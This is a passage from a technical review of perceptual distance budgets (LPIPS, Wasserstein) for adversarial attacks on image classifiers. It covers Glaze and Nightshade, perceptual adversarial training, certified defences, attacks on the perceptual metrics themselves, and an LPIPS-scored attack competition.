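The most direct way to choose $\varepsilon$ is to generate attacks at several budgets, show them to people next to the originals, and keep the largest budget at which few people notice a difference. Laidlaw and colleagues tested budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The test has to use the strongest available attack, because people may notice changes made by LPA at a budget where few notice those made by PPGD.

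An easier method is to measure the perceptual distance of attacks whose size people already accept. *RAID* (2025), a dataset of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports average LPIPS distances of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 for $L_\infty$ budgets of $8/255$, $16/255$ and $32/255$. But the standard deviation at $8/255$ is 0.07, almost as large as the average, so no single LPIPS value corresponds to that pixel budget. *RAID* also warns that people may still be able to see a change with a low LPIPS value.

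A budget chosen for one setting rarely carries over to another, for at least three reasons:

- **The network.** AlexNet's distances were about twice those of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, the same set of attacks averaged 1.13 under AlexNet and 0.88 under a ResNet-50 trained on perceptual attacks, a ratio of only 1.3. No fixed conversion factor would work for both.
- **The version of LPIPS.** Laidlaw and colleagues' distance is unweighted and square-rooted, whereas *GreedyPixel* (2025), which describes another attack, gives the more usual weighted and squared form, but with one weight per layer instead of one per channel.
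- **The resolution.** LPIPS averages over locations. A change confined to 32 by 32 pixels covers a quarter of a 64 by 64 patch, the size used to train LPIPS, but only 1/256 of a 512 by 512 image. If the features inside that area differ by the same amount in both cases, the squared distance is 64 times smaller in the large image. Enlarging the picture itself also changes what each filter sees, since filters have a fixed size in pixels.

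A report of robust accuracy under an LPIPS budget needs to include $\varepsilon$, the network, the weights, the image size and whether the distance is squared.

### LPIPS budgets in tools for artists

The best-known tool with an LPIPS budget is Glaze, which a team at the University of Chicago released in March 2023. Artists use it to alter, or "cloak", their pictures before posting them, so that an image generator trained on the pictures learns the wrong style. As *Glaze* (2023) explains, the software first makes a copy of the artwork in a different style, such as an oil painting by Van Gogh. It then searches for a small change $\delta$ that gives the original nearly the same features as the copy:

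$$\min_\delta\; \|\Phi(x_{\text{style}}) - \Phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2 + \alpha \max\big(0,\; \mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x+\delta) - p\big) .$$

$\Phi$ is the feature extractor of an image generator, $x_{\text{style}}$ is the copy in the other style, and $p$ is the budget, set to 0.05 in the experiments. The penalty has the same form as LPA's, but *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) points out that it is only a soft limit, so a cloaked picture may exceed the budget. Users of the software tested in that study chose between Default, Medium and High without seeing a value for $p$.

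The Glaze team chose a budget of 0.05 after showing 1,156 artists original and cloaked versions of artworks and asking whether they would post the cloaked version on their own websites. More than 92% were willing at 0.05, and 94.3% at 0.03. At 0.2, where the changes are plainly visible, 32.8% were still willing. Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the share of artists who rated the protection successful only from 93.3% to 96.1%.

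A budget based on artists' willingness to post an image measures how much change they will tolerate in exchange for protection, so it can't serve as a threshold for imperceptible attacks. Many artists said they would accept visible changes because losing control of their style would be worse, and over 80% of them already posted pictures with watermarks or at reduced resolution. Scientific American reports that the changes are sometimes noticeable, especially to the artists who made the work, and quotes one who called them a "necessary sacrifice".

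*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* informally compares Glaze's High setting with pixel budgets. The researchers judged pictures from this setting to be no more disturbed than those from two other tools limited to $8/255$ in $L_\infty$.

*Nightshade* (2023), a later tool from the University of Chicago team behind Glaze, uses an LPIPS budget of 0.07 on images of 512 by 512 pixels. It alters photographs of dogs, for example, so that their features resemble those of cats, and a generator trained on enough of them starts producing cats when prompted for dogs. If Nightshade uses the usual squared form of LPIPS, Laidlaw and colleagues' budget of 0.5 must be squared to 0.25 for comparison, which makes it less than four times as large as Nightshade's, rather than about seven times. The networks and weights may also differ.

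Experience with Glaze also suggests that the same setting can be more noticeable on some pictures than on others. The Glaze Project tells users that its changes are more visible on art with flat colours and smooth backgrounds. In an interview with TechCrunch, the team said that textured oil paintings can take a much stronger cloak without looking much different, while an architectural sketch with clean lines on white has few places to hide one. The Glaze Project also found that an attack that strips out the cloak tends to work better on smooth pictures. An artist who draws cartoons may therefore see more of the cloak and get less protection from it than one who paints in oils.

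## Training and certifying classifiers against perceptual and Wasserstein changes

Adversarial training works the same way with perceptual attacks as with PGD. Certificates also cover attacks that nobody has tried. Both methods depend on the distance used to define the perturbation budget.

### Perceptual Adversarial Training

Laidlaw and colleagues call their method Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT). It keeps the usual contest between two optimisers but replaces the norm ball with a ball in learned perceptual distance:

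$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(\tilde x, x) \le \varepsilon} L_{\mathrm{ce}}(f_\theta(\tilde x), y)\Big].$$

$L_{\mathrm{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when the probability is 0.1.

Training has to solve the inner problem again for every batch of images, and the full Lagrangian attack (LPA) is far too slow for this. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore use a faster version, Fast-LPA, which neither searches for the right penalty weight nor projects the final image back into the budget. Some of its images exceed the budget, which would invalidate a test but here only means that the network sometimes trains on changes that are too large. With Fast-LPA, PAT is nearly as fast as ordinary adversarial training.

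In the externally bounded version, PAT-AlexNet, a fixed, pretrained AlexNet computes the distance. In the self-bounded version, PAT-self, the classifier computes the distance from its own features, so the ball changes shape with every update. Those features are random at the start of training, but even an untrained network's distance matched human judgements better than $L_2$ did. A bigger worry is that the features may become more sensitive during training, so that the same $\varepsilon$ allows smaller changes.

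The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100. The last column counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under all five attacks.

| Training | No attack | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| $L_\infty$ attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
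| $L_2$ attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| One of the five at random | 78.6% | 38.3% | 26.4% | 61.3% | 1.4% | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| PAT-self | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
| PAT-AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

PAT did not train on any of the five attacks, yet PAT-self more than doubled the joint accuracy of the best alternative. Most of the gain comes from the spatial and recolouring attacks. The $L_2$ network did slightly better than PAT-self on the other three, but its joint accuracy could not exceed its 22.8% accuracy under spatial attacks. On unaltered images, PAT-self was 16.5 points less accurate than the ordinarily trained network, but only 2.7 points less accurate than the $L_2$ network.

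On CIFAR-10, where the joint score covers four attacks (all but JPEG), PAT-AlexNet reached 27.8% and PAT-self 21.9%. Training each time on whichever of the four attacks did the most damage gave 21.4% and took about four times as long as PAT. PAT-AlexNet's lead is partly offset by its lower accuracy on unaltered images, which was 71.6%, compared with 82.4% for PAT-self and 84.0% for the network trained on the most damaging attack.

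Under spatial attacks, PAT-AlexNet even outperformed a network trained only on those attacks, with 64.5% accuracy against 53.9%. But under the usual $L_\infty$ budget of $8/255$ its accuracy was 28.7%, compared with 49.0% for the network trained for that budget. Training on the $L_\infty$ ball is therefore still the better choice when the attacker is known to stay inside it.

Against LPA, however, even the best PAT networks kept only 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. PAT therefore gives some robustness to several familiar attacks inside the perceptual ball, but very little across the whole ball. This may be partly because PAT trains against a weaker attack than LPA, and because the test budget allows some visible changes.

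### How PAT fared in later benchmarks

Laidlaw and colleagues presented these results at a conference in 2021. Two years later, *MultiRobustBench* gave a broader picture for CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues compared each defended network with specialists. For every attack $P$, at each of its 20 strengths, they trained a small network on that attack alone and recorded its accuracy $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$. A defended network $h$ then gets the worst-case score

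$$100 \times \min_{P} \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)} .$$

If the specialist is right on 50% of images and the defended network on 1.5%, the ratio for that attack is 3%. PAT-AlexNet had the second-highest worst-case score of the 16 networks, 3.04. A later variant of PAT with an extra regularisation term scored highest, at 3.30.

A minimum over 180 attacks is a harsh measure because it depends only on the worst result. When Dai and colleagues averaged the ratios instead, a network trained on $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks with additional data scored best, at 67.76. The three networks that led the worst-case ranking, two of them trained on perceptual attacks, ranked fourth to sixth by average ratio and had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images. PAT-AlexNet also had a small advantage because the benchmark includes LPIPS attacks like those it was trained on.

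Spatial attacks, which move pixels, were the hardest to resist. Against elastic distortions, which bend the image smoothly, the best network averaged 38.48% of the specialists' accuracy. Against the other kind of spatial attack, PAT had the best average, 50.35%.

Dai and colleagues also trained their own PAT networks to see what would help. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because the networks became weaker against elastic distortions. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average score and left the worst-case score about the same. Larger networks usually did worse than smaller ones, the opposite of what researchers had found for pixel norms, and may have fit the training attack more closely.

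The elastic distortions come from tests for unforeseen attacks that Daniel Kang and colleagues published in 2019. In 2023 the project grew into ImageNet-UA, which adds eighteen attacks that no $L_p$ budget describes. Its creators found that the usual robustness measures do not capture how well a classifier handles attacks it was not trained on. This supports Laidlaw and colleagues' reason for moving beyond $L_p$ norms, but not their specific choice of distance.

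### Keeping large perturbations faithful to the label

A perceptual distance can also improve training inside an $L_\infty$ ball. At $16/255$ on CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training goes wrong when the attacked frog starts to look like a deer. Addepalli and colleagues avoid this by adding LPIPS to the attack, which looks for the change $\delta$ within the $L_\infty$ budget that maximises

$$L_{\mathrm{ce}}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) - \lambda\, \mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x+\delta) .$$

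The attack maximizes the loss minus $\lambda$ times the LPIPS distance. Suppose one change to an image of a frog raises the loss to 3.0 at a distance of 1.5, and another raises it to 2.5 at a distance of 0.4. With $\lambda = 1$, the first scores 1.5 and the second 2.1, so the attack selects the second, which is more likely to leave the image looking like a frog. Addepalli and colleagues compute the distance using a running average of the weights of the network being trained, because the standard AlexNet would not distinguish changes that alter what the image shows from changes that don't.

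Once the training budget exceeds three quarters of its final size, they alternate these attacks with ordinary ones, which may change the label. For an ordinary attack with change $\tilde\delta$, the network's target is a mixture of two of its own predictions,

$$\alpha f_\theta(x) + (1-\alpha) f_\theta(x + \hat\delta),$$

where $\hat\delta$ is an attack with a budget at least as large as the final one. If the network gives the original a 0.9 probability of being a frog and the heavily attacked version 0.2, then $\alpha = 0.8$ makes the target 0.76. The network may thus become less sure as the frog fades. This uses the network's prediction in place of a person's judgement, which is reasonable only if the network is already robust enough that attacks on it resemble the new class.

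Addepalli and colleagues compared their method with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a leading method at the time, which also shifts the network's weights in a harmful direction during training. Both rows use the same large network on CIFAR-10.

| Method | No attack | AutoAttack, $8/255$ | Gradient-free attacks, $16/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% |
| Addepalli and colleagues | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% |

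They chose gradient-free attacks for the larger budget because these search by trial and error and tend to leave the label unchanged. The improvement was greatest on high-contrast images, where a change of $16/255$ is less likely to make the image show a different object.

Only part of the improvement comes from LPIPS. On a smaller network, removing the LPIPS term reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 80.24% to 78.47%, and accuracy under a strong gradient attack at $8/255$ from 51.40% to 50.60%. Removing it raised accuracy under the same attack at $16/255$ from 22.73% to 24.05%. That rise isn't clearly an improvement, since some of the additional answers counted as correct may be for images that no longer look like their labeled class, such as a frog altered to look like a deer.

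### A certificate stated in LPIPS

All these accuracies are upper bounds that a better attack could lower. Voráček and Hein proved a lower bound for LPIPS, to their knowledge the first, by using a much simpler classifier. It turns an image into its LPIPS feature vector $\phi(x)$ with a fixed AlexNet, then gives the image the class of the nearest prototype. The prototypes are points in the same feature space, stored for each class, and training moves only them.

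The basic proof needs only the triangle inequality. Let $a$ be the distance from the image to the nearest prototype of the correct class, and $b$ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. An attacker who moves the image by $r$ can increase $a$ by at most $r$ and reduce $b$ by at most $r$. The answer therefore cannot change as long as $a + r < b - r$, or

$$r < \frac{b-a}{2} .$$

With $a = 1.0$ and $b = 1.8$, no change smaller than 0.4 can alter the answer.

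This bound is usually too cautious, because it assumes that the attacker can move directly away from one prototype and directly towards another at the same time. Unweighted LPIPS is an ordinary straight-line distance between feature vectors, so the points equally far from two prototypes form a flat surface. Let $a$ again be the distance from the image to the nearest correct prototype, $b_j$ its distance to one particular wrong prototype, and $m_j$ the distance between those two prototypes. The image's distance from the surface is then

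$$\frac{b_j^2 - a^2}{2\,m_j} .$$

Suppose the correct prototype is at $(0,0)$, the wrong one is at $(4,0)$ and the image is at $(1,3)$. The triangle inequality guarantees a radius of only 0.54, but the decision boundary is the line $x=2$, which is 1 unit from the image. With many prototypes, the certificate uses the smallest such distance to a boundary over all the wrong prototypes.

Voráček and Hein got a further large improvement by using the way LPIPS normalises features. The channel vector at each location has a fixed length, and AlexNet's activations are never negative, so the features of images lie in a small, curved part of the feature space. The nearest point on the flat decision boundary usually lies outside that part, and excluding such points gives a larger certified radius. The calculation still includes some points that no image can produce, so the radius is smaller than it could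 be but never too large.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier was 80.3% accurate without an attack, while an earlier prototype classifier that compared pixels was 48.6% accurate. At the LPIPS budget of 0.5, the proof guaranteed robustness for 40.5% of the test images, and the LPA attack lowered accuracy to 70.3%, so the true robust accuracy is between 40.5% and 70.3%. PAT-AlexNet was 71.6% accurate without an attack and at most 9.8% accurate under attack at the same budget.

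The same classifier has little defence against small pixel changes. Its accuracy was 49% at an $L_\infty$ budget of $1/255$, 23% at $2/255$, 2% at $4/255$ and 0% at $8/255$. These figures are consistent with the certificates, because the changes that fool the classifier on the 40.5% of images with a certificate must be more than 0.5 away in LPIPS. LPIPS therefore treats some pixel noise that people would hardly notice as a large change, and the certificates don't cover it.

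These results also cast doubt on the idea that robustness under LPIPS carries over to other attacks. It carried over to a degree for PAT but not for the prototype classifier, and Voráček and Hein leave the question open. A plausible explanation is that PAT trains a whole network on attacked images, while the prototype classifier keeps an ordinary AlexNet, whose features can change a lot when the pixels change slightly. A feature network with a Lipschitz bound, such as the one in the perceptual distance LipSim, would limit that change.

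### Wasserstein smoothing

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi developed the first certificate for the image Wasserstein distance in 2019. Their method, Wasserstein smoothing, works with the flow of brightness between neighbouring pixels instead of following the range of each pixel through the network.

Any movement of brightness across an image can be broken into horizontal and vertical steps between neighbouring pixels. Let $\delta$ be a list with one signed number for each pair of neighbouring pixels, giving the amount and direction of the brightness that moves between them. If distance is measured in steps, the Wasserstein distance between two images is the smallest $\|\delta\|_1$ among the flows that turn one image into the other. An attack with budget $\varepsilon$ is then a choice of $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_1 \le \varepsilon$, so the problem becomes one about an $L_1$ ball.

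The classifier now adds random noise to the flows:

1. For each border, draw a random flow from a Laplace distribution, whose density at $t$ is proportional to $e^{-|t|/b}$.
2. Move brightness across the borders accordingly and classify the result.
3. Repeat many times and return the most common answer.

An attack only shifts the centre of the noise from 0 to $\delta$. With Laplace noise, such a shift can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\|\delta\|_1/b}$. If the most common class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the attacker can reduce the first to no less than $e^{-\varepsilon/b}p_A$ and raise the second to no more than $e^{\varepsilon/b}p_B$. The answer therefore stays the same for every

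$$\varepsilon < \frac{b}{2}\,\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} .$$

With $b = 0.01$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the certified radius is 0.011. If the cost is based on straight-line distance, the radius must be divided by $\sqrt2$, since a diagonal move takes two steps. The classifier estimates both probabilities from samples, so the certificate holds with a chosen high probability.

A larger radius requires more noise. To certify a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, even with $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, $b$ has to be about 0.044. If a digit has the total brightness of 100 white pixels, each white pixel holds 0.01 of that total, so the average random flow across each border between neighboring pixels would exceed the brightness of four white pixels. Few digits would remain legible, which limits the method to small radii.

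The certificate also shares the blind spots of the Wasserstein distance, so it gives no protection against a slight overall brightening.

### Robustness to shifts of the whole dataset

Distributionally robust training puts the Wasserstein ball around the data distribution, so the attacker can share one budget across all the images. Searching over all possible distributions is impractical, so researchers use a dual form of the problem. As stated by Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, it is

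$$\sup_{Q:\,C(P,Q)\le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[L] = \inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{\tilde z}\big(L(\tilde z) - \lambda\, c(z,\tilde z)\big)\Big]\Big\} .$$

Here $z$ is an image with its label, the ground cost $c(z,\tilde z)$ measures the change from $z$ to $\tilde z$, and $C$ is the average ground cost under the transport plan that minimizes it. The attacker may change each image by any amount but incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of ground cost, so training can again attack the images one at a time.

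One of the two inequalities in this equation is easy to check. For any change from $z$ to $\tilde z$, the new loss $L(\tilde z)$ is at most the inner supremum for $z$ plus the penalty $\lambda c(z,\tilde z)$. If we average over a transport plan whose average transport cost is at most $r$, the expected new loss is at most the average supremum plus $\lambda r$. This bound holds for every $\lambda \ge 0$, not only the optimal one.

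Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi built a training method on this in 2018. They fixed $\lambda$ and usually measured perturbations by squared $L_2$ distance. If the loss is smooth and $\lambda$ is large enough, the inner problem has a single maximum that gradient steps can find. The right-hand side then gives a certificate. For example, if $\lambda = 2$, $r = 0.1$ and the average inner supremum is 0.5, the average loss cannot exceed $2 \times 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.7$ under any shift of the data within the budget $r$. The certificate bounds only the average loss, so any particular image may still be misclassified.

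A fixed price corresponds to some budget, but the developer does not get to choose which. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* starts from the budget $\delta$ instead and approximates the best attack for small values of it. With an $L_\infty$ ground cost and a Wasserstein-2 ball, the attack moves each pixel of image $x$ up or down by

$$\delta\,\frac{\|\nabla_x L\|_1}{\Upsilon}, \qquad \Upsilon = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x L\|_1^2\big]} .$$

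If two images have gradients of size 3 and 1, $\Upsilon$ is $\sqrt5$. With $\delta = 8/255$, the first image changes by about $10.7/255$ and the second by $3.6/255$. The attack makes larger changes to images where the loss rises faster, and it leaves images the network already gets wrong unchanged because its loss is constant on them. Computing $\Upsilon$ exactly would require a pass over all the training images after every update, so the method estimates it from a tenth of them.

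Sharing the budget across images makes the attacker much stronger. One CIFAR-10 network from the RobustBench leaderboard was 70.6% accurate when every image had its own budget of $8/255$, but 52.1% accurate when the attacker could share that budget. Training for up to 20 more epochs (passes over the data) against the shared-budget attack raised accuracy under that attack by 1.2 to 9.7 points for all five networks tested, but lowered their accuracy on unaltered images by 1.0 to 3.6 points. Accuracy under the per-image attack rose by two to three points for the two networks trained only on CIFAR-10 and fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the three trained with extra images. These tests used 20-step PGD attacks, so stronger attacks might lower all the robust accuracies.

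None of this makes the budget more perceptual, because the ground cost is still a pixel norm. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) describes the most popular ground cost as zero within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original image and infinite beyond it. With that cost, the attacker gains nothing by sharing the budget across images, and the problem becomes ordinary adversarial training. Birrell and Shen study softer versions that let an image move beyond $\varepsilon$, at a growing penalty, when an especially effective attack lies just outside, but the penalty still depends on a norm of the pixel difference.

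The dual form doesn't require a norm. If the cost is zero within an LPIPS distance of $\varepsilon$ and infinite beyond it, the training problem is exactly the PAT problem, with all the errors of LPIPS. Other learned distances would also work in the formula, but some of the theory would not apply to them. For example, Birrell and Shen prove that the worst-case loss on a large enough training sample is close to the worst-case loss on the full data distribution, but their proof assumes a cost tied to a norm and a loss with a Lipschitz bound under that norm.

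## Testing whether the distance itself can be fooled

LPIPS uses a trained network, and trained networks have adversarial examples, so an attacker can target the distance as well as the classifier. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, state that a perceptual distance should be large when people see a large difference between two images and small when people find them similar. A distance can therefore fail by overestimating an invisible change or underestimating an obvious one.

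Suppose a threat model allows every image within a learned distance of 0.5 from the original. If invisible noise moves an image to a distance of 1.2, the threat model wrongly excludes the noisy image. Measured robust accuracy is then too high, because the evaluation doesn't include that noise. Running a pixel-norm attack as well mostly fixes this, since noise of this kind is small in $L_\infty$.

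Underestimated distances are harder to fix than overestimated ones. If the learned distance puts a picture of a bus only 0.4 from a picture of a panda, within the attack budget, a classifier that correctly answers "bus" counts as fooled, and adversarial training teaches it to answer "panda". Running more attacks doesn't help, and shrinking the budget also excludes changes the classifier should withstand.

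Attacks within a perceptual budget also exploit underestimates, because changes to which the distance is insensitive use little of the budget. An overestimate only uses up the budget sooner. Underestimates are therefore the more serious failure for a threat model, yet most attacks on perceptual distances have tested for overestimates.

### Invisible changes that inflate the distance

*R-LPIPS* uses PGD to search for a change of at most 0.05 per pixel value that moves a photograph's LPIPS features as far as possible. On the ImageNet-100 validation photographs, nearly every LPIPS distance ended above 0.5, which the paper treats as the point where people notice a change.

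Both numbers need caution. In the crowd study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people judged only 27% of the strongest attack's images to be different at a budget of 0.5, so 0.5 is not a sharp threshold. A change of 0.05 is almost 13 brightness levels out of 255. *R-LPIPS* describes this change as nearly imperceptible but did not test that with people. The experiment therefore shows that small noise can greatly inflate LPIPS, but not that all of the noise was invisible.

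Kettunen and colleagues found that a small $L_2$ change to a photograph can put it farther from the original in LPIPS distance than the average distance between different photographs in their test set. They chose the changes to maximise the LPIPS distance from the original. The altered copies ended up at 3.12 times the average distance with VGG features and 1.74 times with SqueezeNet, a smaller network.

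Because distances differ in scale, Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, counted reversed rankings instead. They took 12,227 forced-choice questions from BAPPS on which all the human answers agreed. In each, they altered the distorted patch that was closer to the reference until the distance ranked it as the farther one. If $s_{\text{near}}$ and $s_{\text{far}}$ are the distances of the two patches from the reference, the attack raises

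$$J = \left(\frac{s_{\text{far}}}{s_{\text{far}} + s_{\text{near}}} - 1\right)^2 .$$

With distances of 0.1 and 0.4, the fraction is 0.8 and $J$ is 0.04. If noise raises the smaller distance to 0.5, the fraction falls to 0.44 and $J$ rises to 0.31. The ranking reverses when the fraction falls below 0.5.

Every distance tested was vulnerable, including older hand-designed ones, so the problem is not confined to neural networks. PGD, its one-step version, and an attack that changes a single pixel all worked. In one example, PGD reversed the LPIPS ranking with a root-mean-square change of about two brightness levels.

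The attacks also transferred to other distances. Ghildyal and Liu bent images slightly to fool LPIPS with AlexNet, and the same images reversed the rankings of other distances whose parameters the attack never used. Adding PGD noise to the bending made the transferred attacks more effective. If several perceptual distances give the same result for an attacked image, they may all be wrong for the same reason.

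Croce and colleagues attacked the reference image because a change to it affects both comparisons. They used the NIGHTS triplets, on which people had agreed unanimously, and changed each pixel value by at most $4/255$.

| Distance | Agreement with people, no attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the attack reversed almost every choice. DreamSim agrees best with people on ordinary images but is no more robust to the attack than the others. The attack may move the reference away from the similar variation, towards the other one, or both, so these figures can combine both kinds of error.

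### Different pictures at a small distance

Kettunen and colleagues also tested for underestimates directly. They took a photograph $a$ and a different photograph $b$, and looked for the image closest to $b$ that LPIPS still placed near $a$:

$$\min_x \; \|x - b\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(a,x) \le \varepsilon .$$

Kettunen and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to the distance between $a$ and a slightly noisy copy of it. Over 30 photographs, the resulting images were no farther from $a$ than the noisy copy under LPIPS with VGG, but on average 16.2 times as far in $L_2$. A large $L_2$ distance does not prove a visible change, as the shifted stripes show. But they describe these images as wildly different from the originals, and their published examples support this, though they did not run a study with participants.

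Both errors seem to have the same cause. Near a photograph $x_0$, a small change $v$ gives a distance of about

$$d(x_0, x_0 + v) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^\top H v ,$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how steeply the distance rises in each direction. Its largest eigenvalue gives the steepest direction and its smallest the flattest. For LPIPS, the ratio between them averaged about 112 million. The distance grows with the square of the change, so a change in the flattest direction can be over 10,000 times as long as one in the steepest direction before it costs the same, as long as the approximation holds. Noise in steep directions produces overestimates. Changes in flat directions produce underestimates, and those are the directions that Perceptual PGD favours.

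Distances between whole-image embeddings have the same weakness. Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey image and adjusted it to make its CLIP embedding as similar as possible to a photograph's. The result looked like noise. Under a limit on the cosine distance between CLIP embeddings, replacing a photograph with noise could therefore count as a small change.

Their attack on the filter for pornographic images shows how someone might use such errors. The attacker changes each pixel value of an unsafe picture by at most $8/255$ to move its embedding towards those of 16 harmless pictures. The attacker knows the network but not the labelled examples that the filter compares each picture with. With DreamSim, the filter recognised 95.6% of the unaltered unsafe pictures and 5.4% of the attacked ones. For 84.0% of the attacked pictures, the closest example was harmless, although a person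 would see no resemblance.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* also compared images with text, and its search easily produced images that looked like noise but had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to a caption. An ordinary photograph of a cat has a similarity of about 0.3 with the caption "an image of a cat". The noise-like images varied in over 135,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, whereas natural photographs of one kind of scene vary in about 20.

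This is only indirect evidence about distances between images. Two embeddings that both have a similarity of 0.6 with the same caption can have a similarity as low as $0.6^2 - 0.8^2 = -0.28$ with each other, so the noise images need not be close to any photograph. But the finding shows how little an embedding constrains the pixels. Even the most robust classifiers in the study assigned high confidence to images that varied in about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of the same classes.

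### Using LPIPS to compare kinds of attack

Researchers often use LPIPS to decide which of two attacks changes images less. An attack on a classifier can distort this comparison even if it doesn't target LPIPS, because it changes the classifier's features, and LPIPS may compute the distance with a similar network.

appliedAI, a German AI organisation, tested this on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. PGD with a budget of 0.05 fooled a VGG classifier on 99% of them. For comparison, the experimenters took the perturbations made for some photographs and added them to others. These mismatched perturbations fooled the classifier only 7.2% of the time. If LPIPS measured only how visible the noise was, they reasoned, both sets of images should have similar scores.

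With VGG features, the attacked images had clearly higher LPIPS scores than the mismatched ones. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores (here an ordinary distance between two histograms) was 0.181 with VGG features but only 0.005 with AlexNet features. For PGD, computing LPIPS with a different network appeared to solve the problem.

Computing LPIPS with a different network did not solve the problem for Wasserstein attacks. The experimenters ran the attacks of Wu and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues against the same classifier, with budgets that fooled it about as often as PGD had. The scores of attacked and mismatched images differed clearly under the other networks too. Ranking a Wasserstein attack against PGD by LPIPS would therefore be unfair, because the Wasserstein attack itself distorts the score and PGD hardly does. appliedAI concludes that such comparisons still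 need human surveys.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because mismatched perturbations are a poor control for Wasserstein attacks. A Wasserstein attack moves brightness that is already in the photograph, so its perturbation follows that photograph's content and may be more or less visible when added to another. LPIPS scores for the attacked images also fell into two groups. Images with low scores looked almost identical to their originals, while those with high scores had very noticeable changes, so in that respect the scores reflected something people could see. Nobody asked people to rate the images, so we cannot tell real differences in visibility from errors in LPIPS.

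*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) also compares attacks in a diffusion model's latent space with attacks made on substitute classifiers, using LPIPS, DISTS and five other full-reference measures. DISTS values range from 0.085 to 0.148 for its unguided latent attacks and from 0.155 to 0.410 for the other attacks. The two kinds of attack change images in very different ways, so part of the gap could arise because DISTS underestimates some kinds of change more than others.

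*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) is more careful. It treats a fall in LPIPS or DISTS as evidence of lower measured distortion, not as evidence that people cannot see the change. It also compares two settings of an attack only on images where both succeeded, because a setting that fools the classifier only on easy images could otherwise appear to cause less distortion. *RAID* likewise does not call its perturbations imperceptible, even at $8/255$.

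### A competition scored with LPIPS

A contest gives many people a reason to find the weaknesses of a score. In 2021 the Chinese company Alibaba and several universities ran one on unrestricted attacks, which Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe. Entrants could alter ImageNet photographs in any way, without access to the target classifiers. In the first two stages a program scored each entry:

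$$S = 100 \times S_{\text{ASR}} \times S_{\text{FID}} \times S_{\text{LPIPS}} .$$

$S_{\text{ASR}}$ is the share of images that fool the classifiers. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two collections of images. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the network features of each collection and takes the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two. The contest converted it into a score from 1, for an FID of 0, down to 0, for an FID of 200 or more. The LPIPS term was

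$$S_{\text{LPIPS}} = \sqrt{1 - 2\,(c - 0.2)} ,$$

where $c$ is the LPIPS distance, raised to 0.2 if it is lower and cut to 0.7 if it is higher. The organisers added this term to stop entrants from submitting unrelated pictures that happen to fool classifiers.

| LPIPS distance | $c$ | LPIPS term | Score with 90% success and an FID of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 77.9 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 55.1 |
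| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The LPIPS term is flat below 0.2, so an entrant gained nothing by making changes less visible in that range. Above 0.2 it falls slowly at first. In *RAID*, $L_\infty$ budgets of $8/255$ and $16/255$ gave average LPIPS distances of 0.09 and 0.24. If the contest's version of LPIPS gave similar values, the smaller budget would not lower the score, and the larger one would lower it by only 4%. Ignoring FID, doubling the budget would then raise the score if it increased the success rate by slightly more than 4%.

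Most of the leading teams added ordinary $L_\infty$ noise, although the contest was meant to go beyond pixel norms and its rules allowed any change. The team Advers tried many methods in the first stage and settled on $L_\infty$ noise because it earned a higher machine score.

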